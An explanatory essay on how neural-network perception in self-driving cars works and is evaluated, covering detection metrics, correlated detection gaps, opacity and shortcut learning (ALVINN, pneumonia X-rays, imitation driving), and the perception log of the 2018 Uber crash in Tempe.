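# Accurate but Opaque: Neural Networks for Self-Driving Perception and How Their Safety Is Judged

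## How driving perception networks work and how their accuracy is measured

A self-driving car's perception software turns raw measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance by timing reflected light) into a description of the scene, such as a car ahead, a cyclist to the right, a lane edge and a red light. Another part of the software, the planner, uses that description to choose the car's path. Neural networks have handled most perception since the mid-2010s.

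A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To set the weights, engineers give the network labelled examples, measure how wrong its outputs are, and use an optimisation procedure to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The resulting networks are accurate, but nobody can tell from the weights why a given image produced a given answer, or which image will produce a wrong one. Engineers and regulators therefore judge these networks mostly by testing them, so their judgments depend heavily on what the test scores mean.

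### From a camera frame to a list of objects

*CAM3DNet* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-only detector with a fairly typical current design. Six cameras around the car take pictures at the same instant, each 256 by 704 pixels in the smaller version of the system. A first network, the backbone, converts each picture into grids of features at a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the original resolution. A feature is a number that responds to some pattern in a patch of the picture. The network learns these patterns during training. Some match things people have words for, such as an edge or a wheel, but many don't. The coarsest grid covers the whole picture with 8 by 22 cells.

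The features are still two-dimensional, but the planner needs positions in metres. One small network marks likely objects in each picture, and another estimates how far away they are. Combining these results with the camera's known geometry gives each object a point in space. CAM3DNet pools these candidates with 644 general starting guesses and 256 candidates carried over from earlier frames and shifted to allow for motion. Each candidate starts as nine numbers describing an object in a scene viewed from above: three for position, three for size, one for heading and two for velocity. The network then compares the candidates with one another, projects points from each one back into the camera pictures, reads the features there and corrects the candidate. After several rounds, it outputs a list of boxes, each with a class (such as "pedestrian" or "truck") and a confidence score between 0 and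 1.

Other detectors fill in a complete top-down grid of the surroundings, called the bird's-eye view, before they look for objects. They estimate a spread of possible distances for each part of the image, distribute the image features along the line of sight and project them onto the grid. Lidar data can go onto the same grid, which makes it a natural place to combine sensors. According to Pang and colleagues, this approach wastes computation on empty cells and loses detail for small or distant objects. Combining sensors also adds a step that is hard to interpret, in which learned weights set how much the camera and the lidar each count at each spot. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* that nobody can query those weights before the car goes on the road.

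All of this is detection, which means finding objects and drawing a box around each. Segmentation instead labels individual pixels or laser points, which suits things without a boxy shape, such as road surface or vegetation. Most detectors work from a fixed list of classes. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, stress that a detector trained on ten classes cannot report an eleventh. Many such lists have no class for road debris.

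### Modular and end-to-end systems

The self-driving cars Stanley and Boss were both modular systems. In 2005 Stanley became the first autonomous car to complete the US defence research agency's desert race, and Boss won the agency's city race two years later. Separate parts handled perception, prediction, planning and control, and engineers could read what each part passed to the next. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) list weaknesses of this design in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*. People choose the intermediate descriptions by hand, without proof that they are the best ones for driving, and an error in an early part carries through all the later ones. An end-to-end system instead uses one network, trained as a whole, to map sensor data to a path, and that network need not contain a list of objects.

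By 2026 the leading developers no longer divided neatly between modular and end-to-end designs. Tesla trains its driving network end to end, and so does Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* pointed out. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a hybrid. Its components pass each other learned embeddings, which are strings of numbers that people can't interpret, but the model also produces explicit objects, their attributes and a map of road elements. In August Waymo (2026) warned that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures", and described a separate safety layer, also AI-based, that monitors every path its model proposes. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software similarly criticized competitors'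 growing reliance on single end-to-end systems. Waymo is not a neutral party, and outsiders can't inspect either company's software. Safety engineers still tend to reason about the modular layout, which Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) assume throughout *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*.

The choice of design matters most after a crash. If a car with a modular system hits a pedestrian, investigators can check the log to see whether perception listed the pedestrian correctly and in time. If it did, the fault lies in a later stage, either the planner or a fixed rule. If it didn't, the fault lies at least partly in perception. A hybrid system also produces this list, but its path may depend on the embeddings too, so a correct list is weaker evidence that the fault lies outside perception. A pure end-to-end system may have no such list to check. Even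 in a modular system, the log only helps locate the fault and can't explain why the perception network missed the pedestrian, because that network is as opaque as any other.

### Scoring a detector

To decide whether a predicted box has found a real object, testers usually compute intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Seen from above, a car might be 2 m wide and 4 m long. If the predicted box is the right size but 40 cm too far to one side, the boxes share 6.4 m² and together cover 9.6 m², so the IoU is 0.67. For a pedestrian whose box is 60 cm square, the same error gives 0.12 m² divided by 0.60 m², or 0.2, which many tests would count as a miss.

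With a matching rule in place, two fractions follow. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real object. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both depend on how confident a box must be before anyone counts it. Suppose a scene holds five pedestrians and a detector outputs six boxes, here in order of confidence:

| Confidence | Real pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
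|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | yes | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. With five pedestrians, each correct box adds a fifth to recall, so the area is 0.2 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67), or about 0.68. The pedestrian that no box matched adds nothing. Benchmarks differ a little in how they compute the area. Averaging AP over all classes gives mean average precision (mAP), the main score reported for most detectors.

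AP summarizes a detector's performance across all confidence cut-offs, but a car has to use a particular one. At a cut-off of 0.5, the detector in the table finds three of the five pedestrians and raises one false alarm. At 0.25, it finds four and raises two. In a real example, Deniz and Koçyiğit lowered their system's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2, which nearly doubled the number of boxes, from 143,012 to 277,291, and raised mAP by 3.1 percentage points. mAP doesn't measure whether a car should brake for the extra boxes.

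Much published work reports results on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore, with human-drawn boxes for ten classes twice a second. Its official score replaces box overlap with the distance between box centres, using limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m and averaging the results, so a pedestrian box that is 40 cm off passes all four. A second score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), also counts how well the detector measures what it finds. It takes the average errors in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes (such as whether a car is parked), caps each at 1, and combines them with mAP:

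NDS = [5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − error) over the five errors] ÷ 10

On the nuScenes test set, CAM3DNet has an mAP of 57.1% and five errors that add up to 1.44. Its nuScenes detection score is therefore (2.85 + 3.56) ÷ 10, or 64.1%.

Detectors that add lidar do much better. The strongest version of *MV2DFusion* (2024), which combines cameras and lidar, reached 77.9% mAP and 78.8% NDS on the same test set, and in June 2026 the results tracker Wizwand still listed 77.9% as the highest test figure. Scores differ on other datasets. CAM3DNet scores 57.6% on the Waymo Open Dataset under a measure that allows some error in distance. On Argoverse 2, where the sensors cover up to 150 m, it scores 26.6% mAP, the best of the seven camera systems Pang and colleagues compared. All of these figures come from research systems, not from cars that people can ride in.

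Knowing where the remaining errors fall is more useful than knowing their total. Cao and colleagues ran one camera detector and one lidar detector over the nuScenes validation drives and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Both missed the same 31.2% of objects, including 37.1% of pedestrians and 46.0% of bicycles. Distance accounts for much of this, as the share missed by both was 5.2% within 10 m, 19.7% between 10 and 30 m, and 58.3% beyond 50 m. The study used an overlap threshold of 0.3 to decide whether a detector had found an object, so some of the "missed" pedestrians were probably detected but placed a few tens of centimetres off.

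The official score is more lenient, partly because it leaves out the hardest objects. It excludes vehicles beyond 50 m, pedestrians beyond 40 m, and anything that returned no lidar or radar signal. A car at 100 km/h covers 50 m in 1.8 seconds. Deniz and Koçyiğit count roughly 122,000 objects in range in the same validation drives, which suggests that about a third of the labelled objects are not scored.

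### Misses that come in a row

*Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives a detection rate above 99% as an example of what safety engineers usually expect for pedestrians, and adds that current networks fall short of it. At ten frames a second, a detector with 99% recall per frame would miss a given pedestrian about once every ten seconds. A tracker (software that links detections over time) can bridge a single missed frame, but a run of misses is dangerous. Twenty in a row would leave the pedestrian undetected for two seconds. If each miss were independent of the last, the probability of this would be 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low for it to be expected in any fleet.

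A second detector with the same recall finds the same 99 pedestrians out of 100 in every frame and always misses the hundredth, who is wearing dark clothes and standing half behind a van. For a pedestrian picked at random, the probability of twenty misses in a row is one in a hundred, which is 10³⁸ times the probability for the first detector.

A real detector that misses an object in one frame is likely to miss it in the next. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, explain that detection depends mainly on properties of the object and its surroundings that barely change between frames. In their example, a lidar detector lost a car for three frames, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. Before the gap, the tracker put the probability that the car existed at 0.999. After three misses, a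 tracker that treats each miss as an independent event with a 5% chance lowers that probability to 0.11, while one that allows for persistent misses lowers it only to 0.875. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore make the car's software drop a vehicle that is really there, as well as distort safety estimates.

Longer gaps occur in current benchmarks. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, found that a camera-lidar detector missed a real car in the test vehicle's own lane for about 16 seconds. In a nuScenes drive, the same detector missed a lead vehicle for 38 frames, about 19 seconds at two frames a second. One false detection also lasted 19 seconds, with a phantom object some 20 m ahead. Kaul and colleagues count an object as missed if there is no predicted centre within 2 m of it, though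 a planner might cope well with a box 2.1 m off. Between 65% and 93% of the errors in their data fell below the thresholds for serious braking or steering. But mAP gives a missed parked car 50 m away the same weight as a missed car 10 m ahead on a collision course, so a detector can improve its score entirely by fixing harmless errors.

How long a detection gap must last to cause a fatal crash depends on the rest of the system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a stopped car ahead and a tracker that drops an object after nine consecutive misses. After five more misses, the car crashes. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only up to a rate of about 75%, and the length of the gaps mattered far more. This makes it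 harder to argue that a system is safe, because the argument has to connect the detector's performance on single frames to the sequences of errors that, as *The missing link* (2021) explains, create the hazard.

Adding sensors helps less than one might hope, for much the same reason. Objects that are hard for one sensor are often hard for the other. In the data of Cao and colleagues, the camera detector missed 53.6% of objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If the two failed independently, both would miss 21% of objects, but both actually missed 31%. Within 10 m of the car, both missed 5.2%, compared with the 2.9% expected if they failed independently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports the same pattern in small experiments with images of digits, where feeding redundant networks from different sensors made their errors less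 correlated but still far from independent.

### Kinds of opacity

A model is opaque when a person cannot tell from its parts why it produced an output. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), separated three sources of opacity. First, companies keep code, data and weights secret, though a court or regulator could order disclosure. Second, most people lack the expertise to read code, though education or hired experts could remedy this. Third, learned weights are by nature hard to interpret, even for the best experts with full access. The larger version of CAM3DNet has 89 million parameters. Anyone with the file could read them all, but none of them is a rule for recognising a cyclist.

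Cao and colleagues ran into this problem. The detectors they studied have publicly released weights, so they could have examined the networks' internals. They compared the outputs instead, reasoning that an explanation taken from inside one network is specific to its architecture and doesn't carry over to others.

One response to this opacity is to build an interpretable model, whose computation a person can follow. The other is to keep the opaque model and use a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation of its output, such as a heat map of the image regions that supposedly mattered. Zablocki and colleagues distinguish the two by faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation identifies what caused the output. An interpretable model's explanation is faithful by design, but a post-hoc explanation may not be, and its makers may even have selected it for how well it persuades.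 A faithful explanation can still be useless, as a full list of the network's multiplications would be.

Part of a perception system can be made easier to understand while the rest stays opaque. Cao and colleagues built a map of how reliable the camera and the lidar are at each spot around the car. They computed it from distance, direction and the density of laser points, and an engineer can inspect it before the car drives. Adding the map to one well-known fusion detector raised its mAP from 68.5% to 69.6%, but on the strongest detector they tried, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

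A network's test scores hold only for conditions like those of the test, which makes its opacity matter more. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained and tested a model and those in which it is used, such as another city, lower sun, or a kind of vehicle missing from the training data. Pavlitska and colleagues list failure on such unfamiliar data first among the limitations of driving networks. Developers try to contain the problem by declaring an operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work, and keeping the car inside it. They describe this domain in human terms, such as "dry roads" or "below 60 km/h". But the network may depend on something the description omits, such as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about.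 A car can therefore be well inside its declared domain but in conditions where its test scores no longer apply.

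## ALVINN: a network that steered by the grass beside the road

Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to steer a van. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a very small end-to-end system that turned a camera picture into a steering direction. The first version, described in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988), learned from simulated road images, and later versions learned from real driving. When one of these later versions swerved at a bridge, Pomerleau found that it had been steering by the grass beside the road.

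*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes how the later versions of ALVINN worked. Software shrank each camera picture to 30 by 32 pixels and converted it to shades of grey that made pavement bright and grass dark. All 960 pixels fed each of four "hidden units", which added up their weighted inputs and passed on a number between −1 and 1. The hidden units fed a row of 30 output units, which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the most active part of the row set the steering. The network had 960 × 4 + 4 × 30, or 3,960, connections.

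Training took about four minutes. While a person drove, the computer trained the network on each camera picture paired with the driver's steering at that moment. A good driver rarely strays, so the recordings contained almost no examples of how to get back to the middle of the road. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each picture in 14 ways, to imitate the view from a van out of position, and calculated the steering that would correct each error. He also kept a balanced store of earlier pictures. Without these two measures, a network whose training ended on a long right-hand bend kept turning right until it left the road.

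### The swerve at the bridge

For highway driving, Pomerleau used a second, sturdier vehicle and trained a network on two miles of a divided four-lane road. The network then drove for about four miles until it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along its edge, where the vehicle swerved sharply and the safety driver took over. ALVINN had no separate planner or fixed rule that could have chosen the wrong direction, so the fault lay in the network.

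Throughout the training drive, grass from the central strip had filled the upper left corner of the picture. The further left the vehicle was, the larger this dark patch became, so its size was a good guide to how far right to steer. The patch disappeared when the vehicle was on the bridge.

The Scientific American article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* reports that Pomerleau found the problem only after extensively testing the network's responses to different images. In one such test, described in the thesis, the network's average steering error on 32 highway pictures with a guardrail on the left was more than double its average on the full set of 180. A diagram of the weights was consistent with this result. The connections from the upper corners of the picture were strong, while the centre and bottom had little influence.

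Size alone can't explain opacity. Pomerleau could print all of ALVINN's weights on a single page, while one detector in the previous section has 89 million parameters, over 20,000 times as many. But even in ALVINN, the effect of one weight depends on the others and on the picture. In another ALVINN network, two of the four hidden units seemed only to work against the correct steering direction. Pomerleau presented roads at many positions and angles, measured what each unit contributed to the output, and found that the two units suppressed wrong directions. He concluded that neural networks "are not just black boxes", which was fair for ALVINN, but he acknowledged that the method needs a task with a few quantities that can be varied smoothly. Road position and angle were enough for ALVINN, but no similarly short list describes the inputs to a pedestrian detector.

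He first tried to fix this by adding random noise to every pixel, but that made the steering worse. The noise hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible. He succeeded by altering whole regions of the training pictures, for instance by turning the grass from dark to light or adding a block about the shape of a passing car. After this training, the network relied much less on the corners of the picture. It crossed the same bridge and drove 21.2 miles without help.

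Pomerleau doubted that a longer training drive would have done as well. Bridges are rare, so a network can reduce its total error by steering by the grass, even if its training included a few places without grass.

### Why a held-out test misses a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of failure as shortcut learning, in which a network learns a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, many networks that recognise cows on grass fail to recognise them on a beach.

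The researchers' simplest example is a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to tell them apart by position rather than by shape, as people would, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

The usual test would not have revealed this. Developers shuffle one set of pictures, train the network on most of them and test it on the rest. The test reveals whether a network has only memorised its training pictures, because the test pictures are new to it. But shuffling gives both parts the same coincidences, so the stars in the test pictures are also at the top right or bottom left. A network that uses position therefore gives the same answer to every test picture as one that uses shape. Training can't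 favour the right rule either, since both rules fit the examples. A picture with a star at the top left would show which rule the network uses, but the set doesn't contain one.

Real driving data usually includes some roads without grass beside them. Suppose 1% of highway pictures show a bridge and the rest show a grass verge. On 1,000 held-out pictures, a network that steers by the lane markings might get all of them right, while one that steers by the grass would get 990. Someone who saw only the 99% score might assume the errors were random, when the network actually fails at every bridge. Collecting ten times as many pictures of the same roads would leave the score at 99%.

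### X-rays that give away their hospital

The best-measured example comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They reserved 3,807 X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

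The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the margin of error is wide (0.745 to 0.885), but the whole range is below 0.931.

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), partly because most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from patients too unstable to go to the radiology department and partly because the hospital's labels counted possible cases. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would reach an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but even without the token, most regions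 of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The pneumonia network's scores at each hospital suggest that it used this information. Knowing the hospital doesn't help within a single hospital, where the AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The Indiana figure is no worse than these, so the network probably recognised pneumonia about as well in Indiana as elsewhere. Its high combined score probably came partly from telling the two training hospitals apart.

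An experiment by Zech and colleagues supports this reading. They drew new groups of 10,000 patients from each of the two training hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, and controlled how many had pneumonia. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The stronger shortcut raised the held-out score without making the network better at finding pneumonia elsewhere.

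### Causal confusion in learned driving

Networks that learn by copying human drivers, as ALVINN did, can also learn shortcuts from information about the car itself. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives a classic example in which the network's input includes the dashboard. When the driver brakes for a hazard, an indicator light turns on, and the network may learn to brake whenever the light is already on. Researchers call this causal confusion, meaning that the network's output depends on something that accompanies the driver's action instead of on what caused the action.

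*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two well-known forms. In the inertia problem, a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a network that receives a history of recent observations learns to repeat its previous action. Both rules fit recorded driving very well. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the system records ten frames a second, "stay still" is right for the first 299 of 300 frames. A network with that rule would score 99.7% on the recording but never drive off.

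Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame feedback rather than causal confusion. In a recording, the previous action is always the human driver's, but on the road it is the network's own, so one error can lead to the next. According to the same 2026 paper, the problem is "a standing hazard" of learning by imitation under either explanation, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another.

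Most of the fixes limit what the network can copy. ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving network, randomly hid the car's past motion during training, according to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025). That paper proposes using the output of perception as a training signal for the planner. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) argues that networks "drive by inertia" because of their design, and proposes processing the scene separately from the car's own speed and state.

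### Tests that expose a shortcut

One way to find out whether a benchmark rewards a shortcut is to take away the information that the task is supposed to need. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, took an end-to-end driving network and replaced its camera input with stored features from up to ten earlier drives past the same spot. The altered network had the road layout and the car's own motion, but no way to detect a car ahead or a red light. They retrained it on this input and compared it with the original:

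| Test | With camera | With memories only |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM (version 1), score out of 100 | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| Bench2Drive, routes completed without an infraction | 30.5% | 9.5% |
| RealEngine, score in continuous driving | 88.2 | 72.3 |
| RealEngine, score with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 |

NAVSIM starts from a moment in a real drive and scores the path that the network plans for the next four seconds. If the human driver was already braking, the car's speed and acceleration show this, and continuing to brake is usually right. The altered network also drove slowly where traffic was likely. These cues help much less in Bench2Drive, a simulator test in which the car starts from a standstill and each of the network's actions affects what happens next. A high NAVSIM score is therefore poor evidence that a camera-based network responds to traffic, though the result doesn't prove that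 such networks ignore it.

Outside data, like the Indiana X-rays, can expose a shortcut only where the shortcut stops working. Löwens and colleagues trained the original network without any Pittsburgh drives, then tested it in Pittsburgh using NAVSIM's second version. Its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. That makes it unlikely that the network had memorised the streets, but it doesn't rule out reliance on the braking cue, which works in Pittsburgh too.

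Editing an image is a direct way to test whether a model relies on a suspected cue. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) studied models that watch accident videos, write out their reasoning and choose whether to stop, slow down or keep going. They masked either the object that had caused the accident or an irrelevant one. People changed their decision only when the cause was masked, whereas the models changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Some of these changes may be reactions to the mask itself, but the models weren't singling out the cause. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports a related shortcut, in which driving models plan from the text they receive instead of their own written reasoning.

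Counterfactual scenes go further by changing what the car has to do. RealEngine's safety tests insert road users who were not in the original recording, so a path that was safe without them may now end in a collision. The camera-based network's score also fell when they were added, from 88.2 to 53.8. Geirhos and colleagues add that such a test needs a clear right answer, which rules out inputs such as pure noise.

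A deliberate edit also depends on someone suspecting the right cue. Zech and colleagues trained a network that could tell without error whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from the emergency department or a ward. They noticed only when they looked through the images themselves that the emergency department's scanners stored pictures with black and white reversed. Pomerleau's altered pictures partly avoided this problem because his software changed regions at random, mostly near the upper corners, so nobody had to identify the grass as a cue. But the software never changed the road's width, and the 21.2-mile drive ended where the width changed.

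## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: what the perception log showed

Unlike ALVINN, the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had a modular system, and several of the system's parts contributed to her death. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's self-driving unit had added its own sensors and software, hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel.

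The most complete account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. Investigators built a timeline from Uber's recorded data and a playback, also supplied by Uber, of what the sensors had picked up.

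### The last 5.6 seconds

The car had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its perception software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. The software then predicted the object's path, and the planner changed the car's speed or direction if that path crossed the car's.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
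|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Standing still; not in the way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still; not in the way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
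| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still; not in the way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
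| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the alarm for a right turn on its planned route, not in response to Herzberg.

### How a new label erased her movement

The software predicted each object's path using a goal typical of its class and the object's tracking history. For example, a vehicle in a lane would normally continue along it. The tracking history was the set of positions where the sensors had already found the object. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded this history and treated the object as new. Without earlier positions to show a direction, it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was.

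If the classification then stayed the same for a moment, the software applied the goal assigned to that class. It predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane when it classed her as a "vehicle" or "bicycle", but assigned her no goal when it classed her as "other". She was walking steadily across the lanes from left to right, yet none of the predictions put her in front of the car until 1.5 seconds before impact.

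Even if Uber's software had correctly classified the victim as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because it didn't assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

The wrong classes were perception errors, but Uber had designed the software to discard an object's history whenever its class changed, which made those errors much more harmful. A record of Herzberg's positions would have shown her moving towards the car's lane, however the system classified her. Uber later changed the software to keep this history and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks.

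The late prediction also turned an ordinary stop into an emergency. Uber limited the car's automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, a car traveling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. A correct prediction at 2.5 seconds would have left just enough time to stop.

### The second without braking

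Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking beyond those limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, without sounding an alarm, so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the driver could take over. After that second, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

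Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. So this rule in the planner was partly a response to unreliable perception.

The delay probably did less harm than the failure to predict Herzberg's path. The logged speeds put the car about 22 m from her when the delay began. By a rough calculation, braking from that moment within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph, because the braking would have built up slowly. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph with the same maximum braking. It also removed the delay and allowed emergency braking to reduce the force of a crash. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than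 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of how the changes would work at 45 mph.

### The missing backups

The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

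Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it may overstate how well the system would have performed. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

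The in-car camera showed the driver, Vasquez, looking down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports a different account from Vasquez's lawyers, who said that the show was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat and that Vasquez was looking at a work messaging program on a second phone.

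Investigators who visited the site at night found it considerably brighter than in the car's video, with a clear line of sight. They concluded that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking or steering in time to prevent the crash. In the video, the crash looks almost unavoidable because Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact. Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case against Uber, also concluded that the video was probably inaccurate.

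Uber had made it harder for drivers to stay attentive. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely checked the in-car videos. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. People monitor automation poorly, and they are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare.

### The Board's findings and what followed

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of drivers, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The statement of probable cause doesn't mention the misclassification. The Board expected errors from software still in development, and criticised Uber for failing to protect people from them.

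This weakness was foreseeable, because Uber's drivers often met people crossing away from crosswalks and the company trained them for it. Its cars had also travelled this route about 50,000 times before the crash, so even a long run without a fatal crash is weak evidence about a rare combination of errors.

The Board recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, require every company testing such systems on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and that NHTSA evaluate the assessments. They were voluntary at the time, and only 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 held testing permits in California alone. The Board also asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test, and to have experts review their plans for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive drivers. It asked Uber to finish setting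 up a formal safety management system.

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. In December 2018 Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Polk found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

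### What the log could not explain

The log shows that radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 m away and that the system tracked her until the impact, so a failure to detect her does not explain the crash. Investigators could also see each wrong classification and the path the system predicted from it, and compare both with Uber's rules. This was enough for them to find faults in the design and suggest changes.

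Investigators couldn't tell from the log why the classification kept changing. The lidar data may have resembled a vehicle from one angle and a bicycle from another, but the published timeline gives only the class at each moment, not the reasons for it. The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms and doesn't specify what kind of model classified the objects. It was probably a neural network, which would make it opaque.

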